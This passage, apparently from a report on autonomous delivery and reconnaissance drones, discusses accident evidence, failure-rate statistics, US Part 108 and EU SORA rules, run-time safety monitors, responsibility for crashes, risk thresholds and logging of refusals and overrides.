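Investigators have not yet established why 89 drones were lost in a similar failure at the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026, and a report is expected in the last quarter of the year (ATSB, 2026). Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reports that 83 fell into the water and six onto a boardwalk. The operator, Skymagic, blamed an unforeseen change in radio frequency after takeoff. The company said some drones began failsafe landings because their position had become inaccurate (quoted in Bored Panda, *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*). The pilots then halted the fleet and brought the unaffected drones back.

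If Skymagic is right, the software correctly detected that its position data had become unreliable, and the drones were lost because they came down over water. Robotics researchers Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in ScienceAlert that an autonomous aircraft should plan for an emergency landing throughout the flight, and that the nearest site is not always the safest.

### Why public figures do not give a failure rate

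A single accident can prove that a failure is possible, and Pendleton proved that an MK30 running that software could switch itself off in the air. But accident reports leave out the flights that the software judged correctly, including those it rightly refused, so they cannot show how often its judgement is correct.

Operators' totals do not fill this gap, because they count completed deliveries and not how many orders the operators declined because of weather, how many drones turned back, or how many flights used each software version. FLYING reports that Wing and Zipline have together completed more than 2 million deliveries. Amazon passed 100 deliveries in 2023 and had given no new total by the time of the Waco incident. It aims for 500 million a year by 2030.

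The number of failures is also uncertain. The NTSB did not investigate the Waco incident because it fell below the board's threshold, so a count of NTSB cases would omit it. Including the Pendleton crashes would inflate the commercial accident rate, because Amazon says it designs trials there to push the aircraft to their limits.

Even with a complete count, a few accidents would not be enough to estimate the failure rate precisely. Suppose Amazon had flown 10,000 comparable deliveries and the Tolleson collisions were the only failures. The two collisions had the same cause, so they are closer to one event than to two independent ones. With one event in 10,000 flights, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The loss of 427 drones in Melbourne is likewise little help in estimating how often a show fails, because the same wind affected all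 of them.

To plot a calibration curve, an operator would also have to record the software's stated probability of success before each flight and an independently confirmed outcome afterwards. Suppose an operator reports one failure in 10,000 accepted flights. If its software had given each flight a 99.99% chance of success, the failure rate would match the forecast. If the software had stated 99.9999%, failures would have been 100 times as frequent as predicted, but the reported rate would be the same.

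## Safety rules and responsibility for the decision to fly

Aviation rules in the United States and the European Union allow software to calculate whether a flight is feasible, but a person or company is responsible for the decision to fly.

### Who decides in the United States

Small commercial drones in the US normally fly under Part 107, a set of rules from 2016 for pilots who keep the aircraft in sight. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.49 Preflight familiarization, inspection, and actions for aircraft operation* reproduces the rule on checks before takeoff, which requires the pilot to ensure that the drone has enough power for "the intended operational time". The rule prescribes no method, so the pilot can use a program's estimate but is responsible if the estimate is wrong. The check also depends on an accurate intended time. The 8 km delivery in the first section takes 22 minutes in still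 air, 30 minutes in the forecast headwind of 6 m/s, and 34 minutes in a headwind of 7 m/s. A pilot who checked the battery against 22 minutes would approve the flight in all three conditions, even though the battery can't last 34 minutes.

Flights beyond the pilot's sight need an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108 to replace what DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calls a patchwork of waivers and exemptions. Part 108 was still not in force in early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House has been reviewing the final text since 10 July and that the legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December. The text is unpublished, but a senior Department of Transportation official says in FedScoop's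 *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* that it will be very close to what is already public. The 2025 proposal is therefore a good guide, although details may change.

The proposal replaces the pilot with two roles. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither role requires a pilot's certificate. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* adds that the supervisor would be the "final authority" on safe operation, while a coordinator could watch several drones at once through a simplified interface that limits direct control. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the industry relies on technology partly because nobody on board can take responsibility for the flight.

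Software could apparently accept missions under these rules, since nothing in the FAA's summary requires a person to review every flight. Operators would still have to identify and mitigate any hazards and, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, meet the preflight requirements before each operation.

According to Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, manufacturers would set the maximum range and the weather in which their drones may fly, and operators would have to comply. If the manufacturer's wind limit were 10 m/s, a drone would not be allowed to take off in a 12 m/s wind, even if its software correctly calculated a 99% chance of success. The software could only refuse flights that the manufacturer's limits permit, for example because the drone's battery is worn.

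### Who decides in the European Union

EU rules place riskier drone flights in a "specific" category, for which operators usually need a risk assessment. *Article 11 Rules for conducting an operational risk assessment*, part of Regulation 2019/947, requires the assessment to describe the operation, propose safety objectives, and identify the risks in the air and on the ground, including the danger to uninvolved people.

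The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), although EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, also accepts others. The operator rates the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and the air risk from the likelihood of meeting other aircraft. Measures such as a parachute can lower the ground rating. The two ratings together determine which of six assurance levels applies. A higher level requires stronger evidence about the drone's design, its maintenance and the crew's training. EASA's *Regular update of the AMC and GM* introduces the current version, SORA 2.5, and EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) keeps the material on version 2.0 in force alongside it.

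*AMC1 till art 11 SORA 2.0*, from the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen, gives SORA's purpose as determining whether a proposed operation is acceptable. That operation might be a year of parcel deliveries over one suburb. SORA does not determine whether a particular flight is feasible, so an operation can be acceptable even if a drone's failing battery prevents it from completing tonight's delivery.

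Regulation 2019/947 requires the remote pilot to ensure that the drone is in a safe condition to complete each flight. In an autonomous operation, which the regulation defines as one where the pilot cannot intervene, the operator must assign this task through its own procedures. The wording does not reserve the task for a human, so an operator could assign it to software if the authority approves the procedures. The operator would still be responsible for the result.

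### Machine learning in EASA's guidance

EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, addresses software that learned its judgement from data. It sorts applications by how much authority the software has. At Level 1 the software assists a person, for instance by showing a dispatcher the chance that a delivery will succeed. At Level 2 the person and the software work as a team. At Level 3 the software decides, and a human may or may not be able to override it. A drone that accepts its own missions seems to belong to Level 3, which the guidance does not cover.

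The guidance is also limited to models that stop learning before approval. This excludes the simulated delivery drones described earlier, whose acceptance rules change after each attempt. A company could still collect the fleet's records, retrain the model on the ground and submit it as a new version, but it would need evidence for every version.

Under the guidance, developers of the applications it covers should define the conditions in which the model will work, show that the training data represent those conditions, and monitor whether the aircraft stays within them. A developer who trained a model only on summer flights would have to exclude winter from those conditions or collect winter data.

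### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. For a delivery drone, the main claim might be that fewer than one flight in 100,000 will end in an uncontrolled descent over a given suburb, in winds of up to 10 m/s. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones, each of which needs its own evidence.

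| Claim | Possible evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The drone refuses flights beyond its range | Calibration tests on flown missions | The batteries resemble those in the tests |
| It turns back in time if conditions change | Flights in measured headwinds | The drone measures its remaining energy correctly |
| It avoids obstacles on the route | Surveys and sensor tests | No crane has gone up since the survey |
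| It lands safely after an abort | Trials at emergency sites | The sites are free of people |

The last column is the most useful to an outside reviewer because it shows what would invalidate the argument. Manufacturers would have to provide some of the same material under Part 108. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) lists structural integrity, software and hardware reliability, and safe operating limits among the things a drone's design must address. The manufacturer would then declare that its aircraft complies with industry standards.

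A safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the document as paperwork, and missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. Reviewers can partly protect against this by looking for ways in which the main claim could be false.

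### A simple monitor around a complex component

Engineers cannot easily verify a large neural network line by line. Run-time assurance reduces the need to do so by surrounding it with simpler parts that they can verify. The standard ASTM F3269, from the standards body ASTM International, describes this design for aircraft. For a drone that decides whether to continue a delivery, it could work as follows:

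1. The learned component recommends continuing.
2. A simple monitor compares measurements with a fixed safety limit.
3. If the drone is within the limit, a switch passes the recommendation on.
4. If the drone reaches the limit, the switch hands control to a recovery function that flies it home or lands it.

The limit has to leave enough time and energy for the recovery. A suitable rule for the small delivery drone is to continue only while

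remaining energy ≥ energy needed to fly home + 10 Wh.

Suppose the learned component accepts the 8 km delivery and the headwind turns out to be 7 m/s. The drone uses 10 Wh per kilometre on the way out and would use 2.6 Wh per kilometre on the way back. After 7.1 km, it has 29 Wh left and needs 19 Wh to get home, so the monitor turns it back regardless of how confident the learned component was. The drone lands with its 10 Wh reserve.

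Suppose the battery has aged and holds only 80 Wh, while the monitor still subtracts the energy used from 100 Wh. It turns the drone back at the same point, but the battery has only 9 Wh left, so the drone comes down 3.8 km from home. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function all work as the engineers verified, but none of them can detect the missing capacity. Similarly, a monitor for energy and boundaries would not have helped with the crane in Arizona.

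The share of hazards a monitor cannot sense limits how much the monitor can improve safety. Suppose a drone without a monitor would crash once in 1,000 flights.

| Share of crashes from hazards the monitor cannot sense | Share of other crashes it prevents | Remaining crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 1 in 17,000 |
| 5% | 100% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | 99% | 1 in 50,000 |

Making the monitor detect every hazard it was designed to detect hardly changes the crash rate, but adding a sensor for some of the hazards it missed cuts the rate by about two-thirds. The recovery function needs separate evidence that it is safe, since flying home or landing can be dangerous in some places.

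### Three hundred thousand flights without a failure

To support the claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000 flights by testing alone, an operator needs a very long record. By the exact form of the 3/n bound, the number of consecutive successes required for 95% confidence is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000.

Under Part 108, a delivery permit would cover at most 100 drones. If each made ten flights a day, the fleet would need to fly for 300 days without a failure. With one failure, it would need about 474,000 flights in total, which would take about 16 months.

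A drone must also be much more reliable than the standard requires to have a good chance of passing the test. If its failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 flights without a failure. Even a drone that fails once in a million flights has a 26% chance of at least one failure during the test.

The record applies to the drone that produced it, so changing the drone can weaken the evidence. If a company updates the software every month, each version makes only 30,000 flights, and a month without failures shows only that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The two drones that switched themselves off over Oregon had recently received an update. Ageing batteries, new propellers and different routes can also weaken the evidence. Similarly, according to Transportstyrelsen's text, operators in the specific category cannot automatically claim credit for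 the safety record of drones in the lower-risk "open" category.

Discarding all evidence from earlier flights after every update would be excessive. Those flights remain good evidence about range after an update that changes only the colour of a warning on the dispatcher's screen. They provide little evidence about whether the drone recognises a landing, however, if the update changes how it filters altitude readings. Deciding how much of an old record still counts requires analysing what the update can affect, which can be difficult with a retrained neural network because all its weights may have changed.

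#### Whether simulation and layers can shorten the test

Developers reply that they can simulate 300,000 missions instead of flying them. At the speed of the reconnaissance study, 300,000 one-minute rollouts would take about six and a half days on one laptop. A company could repeat them after every update and catch many new faults. But rollouts provide no evidence about hazards that the simulator leaves out, such as icing.

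Testing can also concentrate on hard conditions. Suppose dangerous gusts occur on one flight in 1,000 and cause every failure. A drone that survives 300 flights in such gusts has a failure rate in gusts below 1%, and therefore an overall rate below 1 in 100,000. These 300 difficult flights replace 300,000 ordinary ones. The calculation assumes engineers know how often the gusts occur and that failures have no other important cause. If one flight in 50,000 fails in calm air because of a software error, the gust tests will not reveal it.

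Layered safeguards can similarly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a crash happens only if the drone accepts an infeasible flight, the monitor fails to turn it back, and the parachute fails. If each layer fails on fewer than 1 in 50 of the occasions that challenge it, all three fail on fewer than 1 in 125,000 challenging flights. Engineers could support the three claims together, at 95% confidence, if each layer passed just over 200 tests without a failure.

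As with the landing sensors, this works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a single loss of power disables both the monitor and the parachute once in 10,000 flights. On an infeasible flight, that fault alone exceeds the target, and more parachute tests on a healthy aircraft will not reveal it. Simulation and layers are still the only practical way to support claims of very low failure rates for software that changes often. They replace many test flights with assumptions about physics and independence, so operators should keep checking those assumptions against real flights after the drone enters service.

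### Blame for a wrong acceptance

Even with good evidence, some accepted flights will fail. Suppose a delivery drone that learns from its own flights accepts an order beyond its range and comes down on a pedestrian. The manufacturer did not choose the numbers that the acceptance rule used that day, the operator did not know them, and the flight coordinator had no warning.

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argues that in such cases there may be nobody we can fairly blame. On this view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. When a machine keeps learning, its manufacturer and operator lose some of that control. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

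In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that using autonomous weapons is unethical because fighting a war justly requires that someone can accept responsibility for the deaths it causes. He thinks no one can fairly be held responsible when such a weapon attacks the wrong target. The programmers may have warned the army that this would sometimes happen. The commanding officer sent the weapon but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. A reconnaissance drone does not attack anyone, so its operator can avoid part of this problem by having a person check its report before anyone fires.

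One unpredictable decision is not enough to support the argument's conclusion that nobody is responsible for the activity as a whole. A delivery company cannot predict which order its drone will misjudge, but it can predict that some errors will occur, estimate how often, and choose where the drones fly. If it skipped tests or ignored earlier near misses, it is to blame for that, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular crash. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) make a related reply to Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They argue that the central question is whether a technology redistributes risk fairly, and that public authorities have a duty to regulate its design accordingly.

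The law can also require compensation without proof of fault. Under British law, for example, people on the ground can generally recover the cost of damage caused by an aircraft in flight without proving negligence. This helps the injured pedestrian but does not fully answer Matthias, because owing compensation is different from deserving blame. If a company tested carefully, disclosed the remaining risk and met a fair standard, perhaps it owes compensation but nobody deserves blame. The same is true of some accidents with ordinary machines.

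Part 108 would make it easier to identify who is responsible. DLA Piper describes the rule's approach as a corporate responsibility model, and CSIS also notes that responsibility shifts from individual pilots to the organisation. The manufacturer would be responsible for its declaration that the aircraft meets the standards. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* advises energy companies to examine what that declaration means for liability before they rely on it. The operator is the obvious party to blame if a drone crashes because it was flown outside the stated wind limit, but the manufacturer would come under scrutiny if the drone crashed within the limit because the range estimate was wrong. Responsibility would be harder to assign if the drone had been retrained on the operator's own flight data.

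Blame may instead fall on the nearest person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how people with little control over an automated system can be blamed for its failures. The proposed operations supervisor could be in this position. With 100 drones each making ten flights a day, a supervisor working the maximum 14-hour shift would have about 50 seconds to accept each flight, with no time for other work. The title of "final authority" would then overstate the supervisor's control over a single flight. It would be fairer to judge supervisors on decisions they can make, such as suspending flights after an unexplained loss of contact.

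### Who should set the acceptance threshold

The threshold L/(B + L) includes only one party's benefit and loss. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* likewise recommends minimising a single measure of cost, so whoever defines that cost decides whose losses count. In a parcel delivery, the company receives most of the benefit, while people under the route bear part of the risk without having ordered anything.

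Suppose the company gains 1 from a completed delivery and loses 19 from a failed one, as before. Each failure also causes an average harm of H to people on the ground. If their losses count equally, the threshold becomes

(L + H) / (B + L + H).

With H at 80, the threshold rises from 95% to 99%. At a 97% chance of success, the company still expects to gain 0.40 from the flight, but the expected harm to people below is 0.03 × 80 = 2.4, so the flight does more harm than good. An H of 80 is plausible if a delivery is worth $5, one failure in 25,000 kills someone, and the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million.

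If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would raise its own threshold to 99%. In practice, insurance caps payments, small companies can go bankrupt, and nobody compensates residents for merely living with the danger, so regulators also set direct limits.

According to Pilot Institute, Part 108 would set stricter requirements as population density increases, using five categories. Flights within half a mile of a group of 100 or more people would need an operating certificate, which involves a closer review than a permit. Near groups of 2,500 or more, the drone would also have to detect and avoid aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The FAA's summary does not give a minimum probability of success for any category.

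These rules can reduce risk, but they can also shift some of it to crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some low-altitude airspace, away from airports and the most crowded areas. Their pilots would share responsibility for avoiding delivery drones, even if they had never seen one. Pilots' associations have objected, and the FAA reopened the public comment period on this question in January 2026. AVweb also mentions a government audit that found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

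A resident's risk also depends on how many flights pass overhead. Suppose 200 drones a day fly the same 8 km route and one in 100,000 flights comes down at a random point on it. A drone will crash somewhere on the route about every 16 months, and one will come down on the 20 m stretch over a particular house about once in 550 years. A risk threshold for individual flights cannot establish whether that is fair to the household. Spreading the flights evenly over ten routes would cut the household's risk by 90%, but the total number of crashes would stay the same and more households would be exposed to them.

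A regulator could set a maximum rate of harm to people on the ground and check it against actual flights. This would be harder to evade than a rule requiring a 99% chance of success before each flight, which an operator could meet by using software that overstates the chance. It would also let an operator accept more risk to its own parcels and drones. Residents should have a say in the maximum rate and in the choice of routes, because they bear the risk without being able to refuse it.

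#### A reconnaissance unit without its drone

A military reconnaissance unit has a different conflict of interest. The staff who own the drones may want to preserve them, while the soldiers who need the information bear the consequences of a refusal. If refusing costs R, the drone should accept when

pB − (1 − p)L > −R, or p > (L − R) / (B + L).

Suppose the information is worth 5 points, losing the drone counts as −10, and refusing the mission counts as −5 because the soldiers go without the information. If the staff leave out the soldiers' loss, the drone refuses any mission with less than a 67% chance of success. If they include that loss, the threshold falls to 33%. The commander is responsible for both the soldiers and the drones, and is therefore better placed than the software's developer to set the threshold.

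As in a rescue, being willing to send a drone that may not finish its mission does not justify calling an area empty on weak evidence. If the drone's camera fails halfway along a valley, the soldiers need to know which half is unsearched before they walk into it.

### Recording refusals and overrides

According to the FAA's summary, operators would have to record each flight's date, duration, route, purpose and assigned staff. They would also have to report certain events, including unplanned landings, loss of control and property damage above $500. According to Pilot Institute, manufacturers would keep flight data for at least two years. These records might not include missions that the drone refused, because a refused mission is not a flight. The summary also does not mention the software's stated probability of completing the mission, or cases in which a supervisor overruled the software.

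Without that information, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the drone misjudged the flight or a person ignored its warning. The overall accident rate can also obscure the difference. Suppose software accepts 9,000 missions and refuses 1,000, but supervisors override 100 of the refusals and send the drone anyway.

| Flights | Number | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the software | 9,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
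| Refused by the software, flown by order | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| All flights | 9,100 | 14 | 0.15% |

The overall record looks only slightly worse than the software's own, although about a third of the failures came from the 1% of flights on which supervisors overruled the software. The company should find out why the supervisors did this. They may have had good reasons, for example if all 100 flights carried urgent medicine.

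A useful log would contain the mission, the measurements available at the time, the stated probability, the acceptance threshold, the software version, the decision, any override and the reason for it, and the confirmed outcome. The software version matters because of the testing problem described above. The FAA's list of flight records does not include the version, so an investigator would have to match each flight with the manufacturer's separate records of changes to the aircraft.

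Logging has its own drawbacks. Delivery records reveal customers' addresses and habits, and competitors could use the refusals to work out where a drone performs poorly. Supervisors may also become afraid to overrule the software, because the log names them if the flight then crashes, whereas nobody finds out if they accept a mistaken refusal. Companies can reduce this fear by also reviewing a sample of accepted refusals and by not punishing supervisors for reasonable decisions that turn out badly.

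These drawbacks justify limiting who can read the log, but not going without one. Investigators and the regulator need the full records. Monthly totals of missions offered, refused, abandoned and overridden, with the number of failures in each group, would usually be enough for the public. Publishing only the refusals could penalise a cautious company, since a competitor that accepted every mission would look more dependable unless its drones crashed.

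A military unit has good reason to keep even the totals secret, because an enemy could use them to work out which weather grounds its drones. The unit can still give the totals to an inspector outside the chain of command. Soldiers who depend on the drone should be able to find out why it refused to fly, since they may have to do the reconnaissance themselves.
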